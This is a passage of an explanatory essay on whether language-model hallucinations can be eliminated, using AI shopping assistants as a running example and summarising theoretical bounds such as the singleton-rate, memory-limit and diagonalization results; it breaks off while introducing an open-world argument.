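# Whether AI hallucinations will disappear, and what the remaining errors mean for shoppers

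## What a hallucination is and how an AI shopping answer is made

A language model is a computer program that writes text by repeatedly predicting the next word or piece of a word. Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on language models. Their answers are just as fluent when they are false. A hallucination is a plausible false statement that a language model presents as fact. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) gives an example. The researchers asked a widely used chatbot for the title of the doctoral dissertation by Adam Kalai, one of the team, and got three different titles, all wrong. It also gave three wrong dates for his birthday.

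In the strict sense, a hallucination must start with the model, but people also use the word more loosely. Shao (2025), in *New sources of inaccuracy?*, describes a case from February 2025 in which Google's AI Overview, the summary above its search results, repeated an April Fool's story about microscopic bees that power computers. Shao counts this as a hallucination, although the model copied the claim from a real page. The broader term "factual error" means any false statement in an answer, including one that the model took from an outdated or false source.

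Wahba reports in *Black Friday will put AI shopping agents to the test* (2026) that 54% of adults have used AI for at least one shopping task. On Cyber Monday, November 30, 2026, US retail sites received 91% more visits from AI services than on Cyber Monday a year earlier, according to data from Adobe's own web-analytics software (*U.S. Cyber Monday Hits Record $15.6 Billion Online*, 2026). Adobe had forecast a 130% rise in these visits for November and December as a whole (Rijo, *Adobe puts US online holiday spend at $275.1 billion, up 6.7%*, 2026).

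These figures show growth from a small base. Wahba cites an analysis in which the consulting firm Bain puts AI assistants at less than 1% of retailers' web traffic. Traffic probably understates their influence, though. Adobe counts people who click a link from an AI service to a shop, so it misses anyone who reads a recommendation and then types in the shop's address or walks into a store.

Nearly all of these people still place the order themselves. A shopping assistant is an AI system that finds, compares or recommends products and leaves the purchase to the person. A shopping agent also acts for the person, for example by placing the order. The payment processor Stripe recorded $20 million in orders from agents between Black Friday and Cyber Monday 2025, according to Landymore (2026) in *AI Is Supposed to be the Future of Shopping*. Stripe processed $40 billion in payments of all kinds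 over the same days, which would put the agents' share at about 0.05%.

### From training to an answer

A model learns to write during pretraining, the first stage of training, in which it learns to predict text using a very large collection of it. The resulting base model is poorly suited to answering shoppers' questions. Given the line "Which laptop should I buy?", it may well continue with another shopper's question, because that is often what comes next on a forum page. Developers therefore add post-training, the later stages that make the model helpful, accurate and safe. OpenAI's *Introducing shopping research in ChatGPT* (2025) explains that, for a feature that compiles buyer's guides, the company further trained a small version of GPT-5 on shopping tasks. It used reinforcement learning, a method that strengthens whatever behavior earns a good score.

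What the model has learned about laptops is stored in a very large set of numbers, not in a table of facts it can look things up in. Those numbers stop changing when training ends, so they don't include last week's price cut.

A model can deal with such a gap by abstention, which means declining to state a fact, for example by answering "I don't know." To abstain at the right moments, a model needs calibration, which means that its confidence matches how often it is right. If a well-calibrated model is 90% confident in each of a hundred statements about laptops, about ninety of them are true. Calibration is different from knowledge. In an example from OpenAI's researchers, a small model that knows no Māori can simply answer "I don't know" to a question in Māori, while a model that knows a little Māori has to estimate how much to trust its own answer.

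The other way to fill the gap is retrieval, which means fetching web pages or database entries for the model to read before it answers. Most people know it as a chatbot's "search the web" function. Shao notes that retrieval can improve accuracy but doesn't eliminate hallucinations, since the model still composes its answer by predicting words. Errors can therefore occur both when the model reads the sources and when it writes the answer the buyer sees.

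### One request for a laptop

Suppose a buyer types "a laptop under $900 with 16 GB of memory and a matte screen." (Memory here means the computer's working memory, and a matte screen is a non-reflective one.) Companies build their assistants differently, but we can use ChatGPT as an example because OpenAI describes it in some detail on a help page, *Shopping with ChatGPT Search*.

The system first interprets the request. ChatGPT may consider notes from past conversations and the user's standing instructions along with the request itself. In OpenAI's example, a user who once mentioned disliking clowns searches for dog costumes, and ChatGPT may leave out the clown costumes even though the user might have been happy with one for a dog. The model can also miss a requirement at this step. It may drop one of the buyer's three conditions, or fail to ask about a fourth that the buyer never typed,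 such as a weight limit or a program that the laptop has to run. OpenAI's shopping research feature asks clarifying questions for this reason. The payments company Visa (2026) built a test of this problem in which simulated customers hold back part of what they need. *AI agents went shopping for TVs and laptops* (Roberts, 2026) describes the test's television task, in which the customer might need a set that works with a child's gaming console and mention it only if the agent asks.

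ChatGPT then searches, drawing on web pages and on product data from shops and from other companies that collect it. Some of that data comes from product feeds, which are files or databases where shops list their products, prices and stock for other services to read. OpenAI says ChatGPT also uses responses that the model generates before it considers any new search results, so what the model learned in training can affect the shortlist. A laptop that many reviewers wrote about two years ago presumably has an advantage over one that came out last month, and OpenAI warns that ChatGPT will not necessarily show every available product. The model can also invent a specification at this point, such as a matte screen for a laptop that has a glossy one.

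Then the model reads the pages the search returned. One page may offer the same laptop with 8 GB of memory for $849 and with 16 GB for $999. If the model misreads the page and matches the memory of one version with the price of the other, its answer will include a 16 GB laptop for $849 that nobody sells. On some sites, the price appears only after code runs in the visitor's browser. A simple automated fetch of the page doesn't run that code, so it doesn't retrieve the price. The News International's *Your AI shopping assistant may be quoting prices stores never posted* (2026) covers a study by BeSeenByAI, a firm that sells services in this area, in which chatbots usually named a price even for companies whose sites showed none. The firm's co-founder Ben Pines says such prices come from outdated pages, third-party sites and competitors, or are invented.

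An AI can give an outdated price even when it reads its data correctly. If a shop raises the laptop's price from $879 to $949 on Monday morning and the feed updates some hours later, every answer in between will show $879. OpenAI acknowledges such delays for both prices and shipping terms.

The system then chooses among the candidate products. If the request includes a budget, ChatGPT gives more weight to price; otherwise other qualities may count for more. The chosen product can meet every condition in the request and still be unsuitable, such as a laptop with a matte screen that is too dim to use by a window. To choose a seller, ChatGPT ranks merchants by factors that include availability, price, quality and whether the merchant is the maker or primary seller of the product. A fake shop, meaning a site that takes payment for goods it will never send, could get in at this step, because its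 operator can set prices as low as he likes and so gain in any ranking that rewards low prices. The other factors count against it, and OpenAI states that its shopping research feature avoids low-quality and spammy sites.

Errors can also enter when the model writes the answer. ChatGPT may shorten product titles, rewrite descriptions, condense reviews and add labels such as "Budget-friendly." According to OpenAI, that label might mean only that reviewers often mention good value, not that the laptop is the cheapest. The model can also invent a specification at this stage. Suppose the buyer asked for a matte screen, but the shop's page lists only the screen's size and resolution. The model may still write "15.6-inch matte display," because the phrase sounds natural and fits the request, and this would be a hallucination if the screen is glossy.

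For most buyers the process ends there, and they click through to the shop, but a shopping agent goes on to place the order. Forter's *Agentic BFCM* (2026) describes agents that "fill the cart, enter the shipping and payment details and check out." Wahba reports that in November OpenAI introduced a "Wallet" that lets agents pay within limits the customer sets. Ordering can add a few errors, such as putting the 8 GB version in the cart, but its larger effect is that the buyer may not notice earlier errors until the box arrives. In Visa's test, more than half of the failed runs still ended in a purchase. Roberts says the law has yet to settle who is liable when an agent buys something it should not have.

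### Which of these errors are hallucinations

The invented specification is a hallucination by any definition. The misread page is one too, though a less clear case, because the shop published two true prices and the model combined them incorrectly. An old price is a factual error that the model copied accurately. So is a fake shop's claim to have the laptop in stock, but that claim was a deliberate lie. An answer may also miss a requirement or suggest an unsuitable product without stating anything false, such as when it recommends a heavy laptop to someone who commutes by bicycle.

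Buyers have little reason to sort errors in this way. Someone who wanted a matte screen and got a glossy one is equally annoyed whether the model made up the word "matte" or copied it from a careless reseller, and returns the laptop either way. The distinction matters when someone proposes a fix. Better calibration would reduce inventions but wouldn't correct old prices from stale feeds. Faster feeds would correct those prices, but they wouldn't remove fake shops. So a company could eliminate hallucinations in the strict sense and its customers would still sometimes get the wrong laptop.

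### Three meanings of "disappear"

Shao calls hallucinations "structurally inevitable," while OpenAI's researchers list the claim that they are inevitable among common misconceptions. The two positions are closer than they sound, because people who argue over whether hallucinations will disappear can mean any of three things.

Under the standard of *no error on any possible question*, a model must answer whatever anyone asks and never be wrong. OpenAI's researchers themselves rule this out, writing that accuracy will never reach 100% because some real-world questions are unanswerable whatever the model's size or search tools. One such question is which of two new laptops will still work in eight years. A model fails this standard if it gets one obscure question wrong, so a shopper learns very little from that failure.

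We can measure whether the error rate is negligible on the questions people ask, but the result depends heavily on the questions. Shao mentions a study in which only 0.6% of ChatGPT's academic references were fabricated when the topics had broad scientific consensus. Shopping is a mixed case because the amount of memory in a popular laptop is well documented and doesn't change, while its price may change overnight.

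The error rate also depends on what one counts. The share of wrong claims is the fraction of statements that are false, and the share of wrong responses is the fraction of answers with at least one error. These can differ widely. Suppose an answer recommends five laptops and gives four facts about each, for twenty claims in all. If each claim has a 1% chance of being false, independently of the others, the chance that the answer has no errors is 0.99 to the 20th power, or about 82%, so nearly one answer in five would contain an error. To reduce that to one in fifty, the share of wrong claims would have to fall to about 0.1%.

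*A negligible error rate once the model may abstain.* The OpenAI researchers have this meaning in mind when they deny that hallucinations are inevitable, because a model that is unsure can decline to answer. In the laptop case, it would write that the shop's page does not list the screen finish and that the buyer should ask. But a model could avoid every error, without helping the buyer, by leaving them to find out the price, the memory and the screen themselves. A low error rate therefore means little without the share of questions that the model still answers. Abstention also depends on the model being unsure. If the feed still lists the laptop at $879 on Monday afternoon, even a well-calibrated model may have no reason to withhold that price.

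## Why training on text produces made-up facts

A base model would make up facts even if every sentence in its training data were true. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues prove this for an idealized version of pretraining in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (*Nature*, April 2026; OpenAI preprint, September 2025). They argue that writing only true statements is in a sense harder than recognizing them, because the model must avoid all the false statements it could have written. So if a model can't recognize true statements of some kind, it will write false ones too, and we can calculate roughly how many.

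### The "is it valid?" test

The "is-it-valid" problem, as Kalai and colleagues call it, is to sort a set of plausible statements into valid and invalid ones. Half are true statements from the same source as the training text. The other half are false statements, picked at random from all the plausible false ones.

Any base model can sort these cards, although nobody trained it to. A base model gives every piece of text a probability, which we get by multiplying the probabilities it gives to each successive word. We look up the probability of the statement on the card and call the statement valid if that probability is above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of plausible false statements. (This cutoff is the probability each false statement would have if the model wrote only falsehoods and chose among them evenly.)

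The theorem then sets a lower limit on the model's errors:

err ≥ 2·err_iiv − |V|/|E| − δ

- err is the share of the model's output that is false. If a text contains several claims, one false claim makes the whole text count as an error.
- err_iiv is the share of cards that the model sorts wrongly ("iiv" stands for "is it valid").
- |V| and |E| are the numbers of valid and false statements among all the plausible ones.
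- δ measures miscalibration. Take all the statements above the cutoff. They make up some share of the model's output and some share of the training text, and δ is the difference between the two shares.

Suppose the training text consists only of statements about the weights of 1,000 vacuum cleaners, with each cleaner mentioned equally often. Each cleaner has 100 plausible weights, one of which is right, so |V| is 1,000 and |E| is 99,000. A model has learned the weights of 500 cleaners and nothing about the other 500. Half of its statements are about the cleaners it has learned, and these are always correct. The other half are about the remaining cleaners, and for these it picks one of the 100 weights at random. Each possible statement about an unlearned cleaner then has a probability of 1 in 100,000, just under the cutoff of 1 in 99,000.

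On the test, this model accepts the 500 true weights it learned and rejects every false card. But it also rejects the 500 true weights it never learned, which make up a quarter of the stack, so err_iiv is 1/4. Statements above the cutoff make up half the output and half the training text, so δ is zero. The bound is 2 × 1/4 − 1/99, or about 49%. The model's actual share of false output is 99% of one half, or 49.5%, so the bound is almost exact in this case.

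The proof treats false statements that the model accepts separately from true statements that it rejects. Each false statement above the cutoff makes up 1/(2|E|) of the test, but the model writes it with a probability of more than 1/|E|, so it adds more than twice as much to the model's false output as to its error rate on the test. For true statements below the cutoff, the argument depends on calibration. If these statements make up half of the training text, a calibrated model must give about half of its output to statements below the cutoff. At most |V| of those statements are true, each with a probability no higher than 1/|E|, so together they make up at most |V|/|E| of the model's output, and the rest of the output below the cutoff is false.

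The term |V|/|E| is small when a question has many wrong answers for each right one, as with a birthday, which has 364 wrong answers. For a yes-or-no question, such as whether a vacuum cleaner comes with a spare filter, the term is at least 1 and the bound is useless. Kalai and colleagues prove a separate bound for multiple-choice questions, which doesn't depend on calibration but assumes the model must choose an answer. They also extend the main theorem, with the same structure, to models that respond to a user's question.

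### Why δ is small after pretraining

The model in the example could avoid every error by writing only about the 500 cleaners it can describe correctly. All of its output would then lie above the cutoff, but the same statements make up only half of the training text, so δ would be 1/2 and the bound would fall below zero.

Pretraining discourages this solution by penalizing a model more heavily the lower the probability it gave to the text that actually came next. A model that gave zero probability to the other 500 cleaners would receive an infinite penalty the first time one of them appeared.

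The general argument is similar. Suppose we multiply the probability of every statement above the cutoff by a factor close to 1, then rescale all the probabilities so they still add up to 1. Kalai and colleagues show that the penalty changes at a rate whose size is exactly δ. If δ isn't zero, a small adjustment in one direction or the other would lower the penalty, and training searches for such adjustments. The argument assumes only that the model is flexible enough to make them.

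A model that gives every possible text the same probability has a δ of zero, so a small δ, like calibration in general, is not a sign of knowledge.

Measurements fit the theory fairly well. The OpenAI preprint reprints a chart in which GPT-4 was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions after pretraining and less so after reinforcement learning. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025) reports tests on four sets of questions, using models from the Qwen, Mistral, Llama and other families with between 0.5 billion and 72 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training). Nearly all the base models were well calibrated when they answered directly, including those with under a billion parameters. Post-training could break the calibration, and so could having the model reason step by step before it answered. These studies measured calibration in the usual sense, which is related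 to δ but not identical to it.

The theorem therefore constrains base models far more than the products that shoppers use. It holds for any model, but it doesn't guarantee errors when δ is large. Kalai and colleagues write that a model after post-training "should be poorly calibrated" in this sense, because it shouldn't hallucinate. The preprint describes a trivial program that never hallucinates because it looks up a fixed set of questions in a database, does sums on a calculator and otherwise answers "I don't know." The theorem doesn't settle whether errors must survive post-training.

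### Facts that appear only once

To use the bound, we need to know how badly a model would do on the test. For some facts, we can estimate this from the training data alone. Kalai and colleagues call a fact arbitrary, such as a stranger's birthday, when no pattern predicts it and a model can learn it only from text that states it. They assume that each question about such facts has one right answer, picked at random from the possible answers and independently of other questions. A base model's error rate is then at least roughly the singleton rate, which is the share of training statements whose subject appears exactly once.

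Suppose the training data contain 10,000 statements of a product's weight, and 2,000 of them concern products mentioned only once. The singleton rate is 20%, so we should expect at least about 20% of the weights the base model states to be wrong.

We can predict the model's errors by counting products it has read about, using a method that goes back to Alan Turing, who wanted to estimate how much of a population a sample had missed. Suppose we shuffle the 10,000 statements and read them one by one. The last statement will be about a new product only if that product appears once in the whole pile, which has a 20% chance. So about 20% of any further statements should also concern new products. A calibrated model gives new products about the same share of its output, but it can only guess their weights. With 100 plausible weights, 99 guesses in 100 are wrong. Most of the errors in this argument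 therefore concern products the model never saw, and we count the products it saw once only to estimate how common the unseen ones are.

The full theorem subtracts some corrections:

err ≥ sr − 2/min|E_c| − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

Here sr is the singleton rate, min|E_c| is the smallest number of wrong answers that any question has, and N is the number of training statements. The bound holds with a probability of at least 99%. For N = 10,000, the third term is about 0.90, so the theorem guarantees no minimum error rate for a collection this small, and the 20% is expected but not proven. With 100 million statements and the same singleton rate, the third term shrinks to about 1.5 percentage points. If each product has 99 possible wrong weights, the second term subtracts another 2 points, so a calibrated model's minimum error rate is about 16.5%. Kalai and colleagues also prove that a calibrated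 model can achieve an error rate just under 20% in this case, so the minimum can't be much higher.

Adding "I don't know" to the training text doesn't solve the problem. The theorem already allows for abstentions in the data and leaves them out of the singleton count. A calibrated base model abstains about as often as abstentions appear in its training text and guesses the rest of the time. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2023) gave the first version of the bound, which covered neither abstentions nor questions from a user.

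### Capitals and vacuum cleaners

Models rarely get the capital of a country wrong. There are only about 200 countries, and atlases, news reports and travel sites often repeat their capitals. The singleton rate is therefore zero, and the bound predicts no errors. But the depth of an obscure vacuum cleaner with its hose attached may appear on one manufacturer's page and nowhere else. There are thousands of such cleaners, and many will be missing from the training data altogether.

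Real product data only partly fit the theorem's assumptions. Shops copy specifications from manufacturers, so even an unpopular cleaner's weight may appear on dozens of pages, and the true singleton rate could be far from the invented 20%. Weights also follow patterns. Cordless cleaners tend to be lighter than upright ones, and this year's version probably weighs about as much as last year's. A model that has learned these patterns will guess better than the theorem assumes, though it can't use them to choose between 2.6 and 2.7 kilograms. The theorem also assumes that each fact can be written in only one way. Shops list weights in pounds or kilograms, with or without the battery, and Kalai and colleagues expect more errors when a fact can take several forms.

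A model can get a fact wrong even if the fact appears many times in its training data. Academics list their publications on web pages, résumés and publication servers, so few references should appear only once in the data, yet invented references are among the best-known hallucinations. Kalai and colleagues suggest that this may happen because a neural network stores titles less reliably than a database does. A model could get the specifications of a widely sold vacuum cleaner wrong for the same reason.

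Miao and Kearns (2025), in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, tested the singleton bound by controlling how often each fact appeared. They first trained very simple models, which predict each item from the one before it, on 10,000 statements about films. As the share of facts that appeared only once (the singleton rate) rose from 0% to 100%, the share of false statements rose from about 0% to about 50%. This gap is consistent with the bound because the models also became less calibrated as the singleton rate rose. They then trained four small language models of older types on invented biographies and again found fewer false statements when fewer facts appeared only once.

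The researchers also deliberately miscalibrated some models. In one model, repeating 5% of the training examples ten times each near the end of training cut false statements by roughly 40%, while accuracy on direct questions stayed about the same. In two GPT-2 models, however, repetition at the end made hallucination worse, while repetition at the start reduced it by 8% to 10%. The experiments support the idea that making a model less calibrated can reduce its falsehoods, but they involved small models and neatly structured facts.

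Miao and Kearns think repetition works because it makes the model stick to facts it has learned well. A later theorem in *Innovation* (2026) supports this explanation. It calculates a minimum amount of false output from the share of a model's output that does not appear in its training data, with no term for calibration. If true statements are rare enough among the plausible ones, nearly all of that new output is likely to be false. Under these assumptions, making a model miscalibrated does little to reduce false output if the model keeps stating specifics that were not in its training data.

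### Errors with other causes

Some errors occur because a model represents the task badly. The preprint's example is a request to count the Ds in "DEEPSEEK," which has one. In ten trials DeepSeek-V3 answered 2 or 3, and other chatbots gave answers as high as 7. Language models process text in chunks, in this case D, EEP, SEE and K, so they don't have direct access to the letters they are supposed to count. DeepSeek-R1, a related model that reasons at length, spelled the word out letter by letter and got it right. The difficulty lay in how the model read the word, so more data about the word would be an unlikely fix.

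Such errors can be unavoidable for a given model design. Language models of the 1980s and 1990s, for example, often predicted each word from only the two before it. Such a model has no basis for choosing between "her mind" and "his mind" after "was completely out of," because the "she" or "he" at the start of the sentence is more than two words back. If both openings are equally common, the model must be wrong at least half the time.

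Unfamiliar questions also cause errors. A model that has seen few trick questions like "Which is heavier, a pound of feathers or a pound of lead?" may answer "lead." Shoppers can easily ask something that few people have written about, such as whether a certain vacuum cleaner will stand upright in a moving camper van. The theorem for user questions assumes that training data contain the same mix of questions that people later ask. Kalai and colleagues call this assumption unrealistic and expect even higher error rates when it fails.

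A model can also learn errors from its training data. If a reseller typed 2.4 kilograms instead of 4.2 and other sites copied the page, the model may confidently repeat 2.4 because its sources agree. The theorems assume that all training text is true, so their minimum error rates are, if anything, too low for real data. According to the preprint, post-training reduces some of these errors, such as common misconceptions and conspiracy theories. It is less likely to correct a reseller's typing mistake.

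The framework also leaves out misunderstood requests. In the preprint's example, a person asks about phones, meaning landlines, and gets an answer about cellphones.

### When memory is limited

The singleton argument depends on facts that were missing from the model's training data. *Hallucination is a Consequence of Space-Optimality* (Guo and Li, 2026) finds that hallucinations remain even without such facts. The paper assumes a closed world, in which every claim outside a known list of facts counts as false, so there are no true claims that the model hasn't seen. The facts are random and rare among all plausible claims, and the model has a fixed number of bits to store them. It assigns each claim a confidence between 0 and 1 and is penalized for low confidence in a fact or high confidence in a falsehood.

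Guo and Li prove that when a model is short of memory, its best strategy is to give every fact the same high confidence, most false claims a confidence of zero, and the remaining false claims the same high confidence as the facts. This is a better use of the space than forgetting some facts or becoming less sure of everything. Similarly, a warehouse clerk might have to recognize 50 long product codes but have room to write down only the last three digits of each. The clerk will accept all 50 codes, along with about one in twenty wrong codes that happen to end in the same digits, and will be equally sure of both.

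The share of false claims that get high confidence depends only on the memory available per fact. With b bits per fact, the share is 1/2^b, so each extra bit halves it. At 10 bits, the model accepts one false claim in 1,024, which would be nearly ten billion of the ten trillion possible 13-digit product codes. Raising the confidence required to answer doesn't help, because any cutoff that rejects these falsehoods also rejects all the facts. A model can accept fewer falsehoods if it also forgets or refuses some facts. As the number of plausible claims grows without limit, though, it can eliminate falsehoods only by rejecting everything or by having unlimited memory.

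Modern models have billions of parameters, but Guo and Li argue that little of this capacity goes to random facts. Grammar and reasoning improve a model's predictions on almost every page, so training favors them, and common training methods also discourage pure memorization. They cite an experiment with invented personal profiles in which a model with about 253 million parameters reached only about 40% accuracy on people who appeared four times in its training data. When it failed, it wrote fluent but false profiles.

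Guo and Li tested the theorem on small networks trained to recognize 15,145 random strings of 15 letters. The networks gave some false strings the same high confidence as true ones, and they used only about 12% more information than the theoretical minimum for the errors they made. When training put more weight on recognizing facts, the networks accepted more falsehoods. The researchers then trained a small add-on to Qwen3.5-2B, a language model with 2 billion parameters, on either 10,000 random 13-digit numbers or 10,000 real ISBNs, the codes that identify books. The false ISBNs had realistic prefixes and valid check digits. The results were 14% to 22% above the minimum. Pretraining helped the model learn faster but didn't noticeably improve the trade-off between memory and errors.

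These tests asked models to judge codes rather than write answers for people, and the theorem fits codes unusually well. A vacuum cleaner's weight takes less memory to store. If it has 100 plausible values, a model needs fewer than seven bits to store it exactly, so a model that set aside seven bits for each cleaner on its list could get all of those weights right. It is unclear how many bits a commercial model actually gives such facts, and for a little-known cleaner the answer may be close to none. Retrieval avoids this shortage because the specification stays on the shop's page and takes up none of the model's memory.

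## What the proofs that hallucination is inevitable show

The bounds in the previous section mainly limit base models. Several other papers claim that no language model of any kind can be free of hallucinations. Their proofs are mostly sound but show less than the titles suggest. The results depend largely on what each paper counts as an error and how much a model is expected to be able to say.

### A truth that contradicts every model

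Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli (2024) give the best-known proof in *Hallucination is Inevitable*. They treat a model as any computer program that takes in a text and always returns a text. They define "truth" as a rule that gives each question exactly one correct answer, and they say a model hallucinates if it gives a different answer to even one question.

The proof uses diagonalization, a method Georg Cantor devised to show that some infinite sets are larger than others. We number all the models and all the possible questions. Each stage of a model's training gets its own number, so a model that has read more text appears again further down the list. Then we define the correct answer to question 1 as something other than model 1's answer, the correct answer to question 2 as something other than model 2's answer, and so on.

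| | Question 1 | Question 2 | Question 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | **yes** | no | no |
| Model 2 | yes | **yes** | no |
| Model 3 | no | yes | **no** |
| Truth | no | no | yes |

Every model on the list is now wrong at least once. The argument works for any list that a program could write out, and one such list includes every language model now in use. In a second version, each model is wrong on infinitely many questions. If questions can have unlimited possible answers, the correct answer to question 100 can differ from the answers of all the first 100 models. Applying the same rule to every question makes model 7 wrong on question 7 and every later question.

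Xu and colleagues conclude that more data, larger models and better prompts can't eliminate hallucination, because their proof doesn't depend on how a model works. Having a model check its own answers can't eliminate it either, because the model and its checks together are also a program the proof covers.

But the proof defines the correct answers by contradicting the models' answers. Suppose question 2 is whether a certain vacuum cleaner comes with a spare filter. If model 2 answers yes, the correct answer in the grid is no, whatever is in the box. In a real shop, the correct answer depends on what is in the box, and model 2 may well be right. The theorem is that no training procedure can learn every rule a computer could follow, so a model that has to cope with all of them will fail on some. It doesn't establish whether the facts about vacuum cleaners are among those failures. It also doesn't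 give an error rate, since one guaranteed error per model is compatible with being wrong once in ten questions or once in ten trillion.

People often cite the result without mentioning these limits. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) repeats the diagonal argument and concludes that every model, however large or well trained, will always hallucinate on some specific queries. That follows for the truth in the grid, but applying it to facts about the actual world would need a separate argument.

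Xu and colleagues do give some examples that don't rely on an invented truth. One is the subset sum problem, which is to decide whether any of the numbers in a list add up to exactly a given total. A shopper who wants to spend a $100 gift card to the last cent has to solve it. If the conjecture P ≠ NP is true, as most computer scientists believe, then any model whose computing time grows only moderately with the length of the list must get some lists wrong. But the proof guarantees errors only if there is no limit on the length of the list. Twenty products have about a million combinations, which an ordinary computer can check almost at once. For a much longer list, a model could answer "I don't know".

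### Infinitely many errors that almost never occur

In *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible*, Suzuki, He and colleagues (2025) accept the diagonal argument and strengthen it by constructing a single truth on which every possible model errs infinitely often. No program can compute this truth, because that program would be a model without errors. But they object that infinitely many errors can still be very rare.

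Suppose half of all users ask question 1, a quarter ask question 2, an eighth ask question 3, and so on. A model that is wrong on every question from the 21st onward is wrong on infinitely many questions, but only about one in a million users asks one of them.

Suzuki and colleagues therefore measure the probability that a model gives an unacceptable answer to a randomly drawn question. They prove that a suitable training method can push this probability below any level we choose, whatever the correct answers are and whatever mix of questions people ask. The method needs enough training examples, with questions drawn from the same mix and an acceptable answer to each.

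Their deliberately crude method, Rote Memorizer, stores the questions and answers in its training data, repeats the stored answer when a question comes up again, and returns a blank otherwise. With enough data, nearly every question people ask has already come up more than once, so the theorem doesn't conflict with the singleton bound of the previous section.

"Enough" turns out to be an enormous amount. Suppose that only 1 question in 200 is longer than n characters, and that questions use an alphabet of A characters. To get the error rate below 1% with 99% confidence, the proof asks for this many examples:

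m > 200 · A^(n+1) · ln(100 · A^(n+1))

Questions of up to 20 characters, written with 26 letters and a space, would require about 10^34 examples. A training set of a hundred trillion examples would be too small by a factor of more than 10^20. The laptop request in the first section has 59 characters, and questions of that length would require about 10^90 examples.

A better training method can't avoid this under the same assumptions. Suzuki and colleagues also prove that with too little data, every training method has an expected error rate of at least one half for some set of correct answers and some mix of questions. The threshold for "too little" again grows exponentially with the length of the questions. They don't think real models need that much data, because language has patterns. A model that understands "How heavy is it?" doesn't have to see every other way of asking. The theorem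 assumes no patterns so that it answers the diagonal argument under that argument's own assumptions.

I would read the theorem as a rebuttal, not a forecast. If a chatbot gets a laptop's memory wrong, the cause is its data or its algorithm, not Cantor's method. But the theorem gives no reason to expect that any data set a company could actually collect will make such errors negligible.

### A program that never hallucinates

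OpenAI's researchers offer the program from the previous section as a counterexample to the claim that hallucination is inevitable. It answers using only a fixed database and a calculator, and otherwise says "I don't know."

The diagonal argument seems to rule this program out only because it allows one correct answer per question, so "I don't know" usually counts as wrong. Xu and colleagues concede that a model that never answers never hallucinates. They add that a model can refuse any number of questions, but once it answers one from outside its training data, it will be wrong in some formal world. The calculator answers such questions, so it is wrong in a formal world where 3 + 8 is 12, but that doesn't make it wrong in the real world.

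The program gives up calibration, so the theorem for base models doesn't imply that it must make errors. It also gives up most of what people want from a chatbot. If a shop built such a program for 10,000 products with 30 specifications each, it could answer 300,000 questions correctly, provided the database is correct. But if a customer asked whether a robot vacuum would fit under a sofa with a 9-centimeter gap, the program would answer "I don't know," even though the vacuum's height is in the database.

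The shop could add a language model to match the customer's wording to the right entry and compare the two heights. This would make the program far more useful, but it could then pick the wrong entry. The counterexample refutes the claim that every language model must hallucinate, but it doesn't show how useful a model can be while making very few errors. Kalai and colleagues regard hallucination as a product of how models are trained and evaluated, not as an inherent deficiency.

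### Saying everything true and nothing false

The lookup program avoids errors by producing very few statements. Some theorists have asked whether a model that learns only from examples can produce every true statement without making errors.

*Language Generation in the Limit* (Kleinberg and Mullainathan, 2024) models text generation as a game. A "language" is any infinite set of valid texts. An opponent secretly picks one language from a known list of candidates and reveals its texts one at a time. After each text, an algorithm must produce a new one from the same language, without being told whether it succeeded. The paper proves that some algorithm will always stop making errors after finitely many examples. This is surprising because older results show that, for many lists of candidates, no algorithm can reliably identify the opponent's language.

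The algorithm wins by being cautious. Suppose the valid texts are whole numbers. The opponent may have picked all of them, including the negatives, or only those from some starting point upward. If the lowest example so far is −40, any number above −40 is safe. But if the opponent picked all the whole numbers, the algorithm will miss most of the negative ones unless it eventually tries a number below −40. If the set starts at −40, that attempt is an error. Later examples may lower the limit to −75, but the same choice arises there.

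*On the Limits of Language Generation* (Kalavasis, Mehrotra and Velegkas, 2024) proves that this dilemma is general. For most lists of candidates, models that predict the next word can't become both valid and broad, even when the examples are random and not ordered by an opponent. *Exploring Facets of Language Generation in the Limit* (Charikar and Pabbaraju, 2024) separately proves a similar result for the original game.

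Both requirements are very strict. A valid model must give every false text a probability of exactly zero, so even a one-in-a-trillion chance of producing a single false sentence disqualifies it. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* points out that most language models fail this test because they give every text at least some probability. A broad model must be able to produce every true text it hasn't seen, which no shopper needs. An assistant that could produce only half of the true statements about vacuum cleaners might still be excellent if that half included the useful ones.

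The dilemma also depends on the lack of feedback. Kalavasis and colleagues prove that if training also includes examples of invalid texts, the dilemma disappears for any list of candidates that we can number. In the number game, learning that −41 is invalid shows that the set starts at −40. Post-training supplies roughly this kind of feedback when people mark a model's answers as wrong, although they can mark only a small fraction of the false things it might say.

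### How far a model goes beyond its data

None of the impossibility results so far gives an error rate, but the May 2026 bound from *Innovation* does. It starts from the "innovation rate," the share of a model's output that doesn't appear in the training data. With probability at least 1 − q,

false share of output ≥ innovation rate × (1 − K/(q·|U|))

Here K is the maximum possible number of true statements, and |U| is the number of possible statements missing from the training data. If K is a million, |U| is a billion and q is 1%, the factor in brackets is 0.9. If 5% of the model's output is new, then at least 4.5% of its output is false, with 99% confidence.

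The proof starts from the assumption that, given the training data, every unseen statement is equally likely to be true. In the example, that chance is at most one in a thousand, so on average at least 99.9% of the new output is false. A standard argument turns this average into the guarantee above.

I find this assumption hard to accept for real products. A model may have been trained on pages that list a vacuum cleaner at 2.6 kilograms and its charger at 0.8. It can infer that the two weigh 3.4 kilograms together, even if no page gives the total. Under the theorem's assumption, though, that total is no likelier than any other number. The paper relaxes the assumption to let some unseen statements be likelier than average, but in the example the bound disappears if a model can infer some of them with near certainty. The bound is therefore most convincing for facts that no pattern predicts,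 such as the serial number on a particular machine.

The paper also reports an experiment that trained simple word-sequence models on 2,350 short customer reviews. A human and four language models then judged whether the generated texts could be reviews. The share of texts that failed closely tracked the share that were new. But the judges only assessed whether a text read like a review, so a fluent review of a product that doesn't exist would have passed.

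### An open world

Bowen Xu (2025), in *Hallucination is Inevitable for LLMs with the Open World Assumption*, rejects the diagonal proof but agrees with its conclusion. One objection to the proof is that real questions have a limited length, so there are finitely many of them, and enough data could in principle cover them all. The figure of 10^90 gives an idea of how impractical that would be. Another objection is that "I don't know" shouldn't count as a wrong answer.

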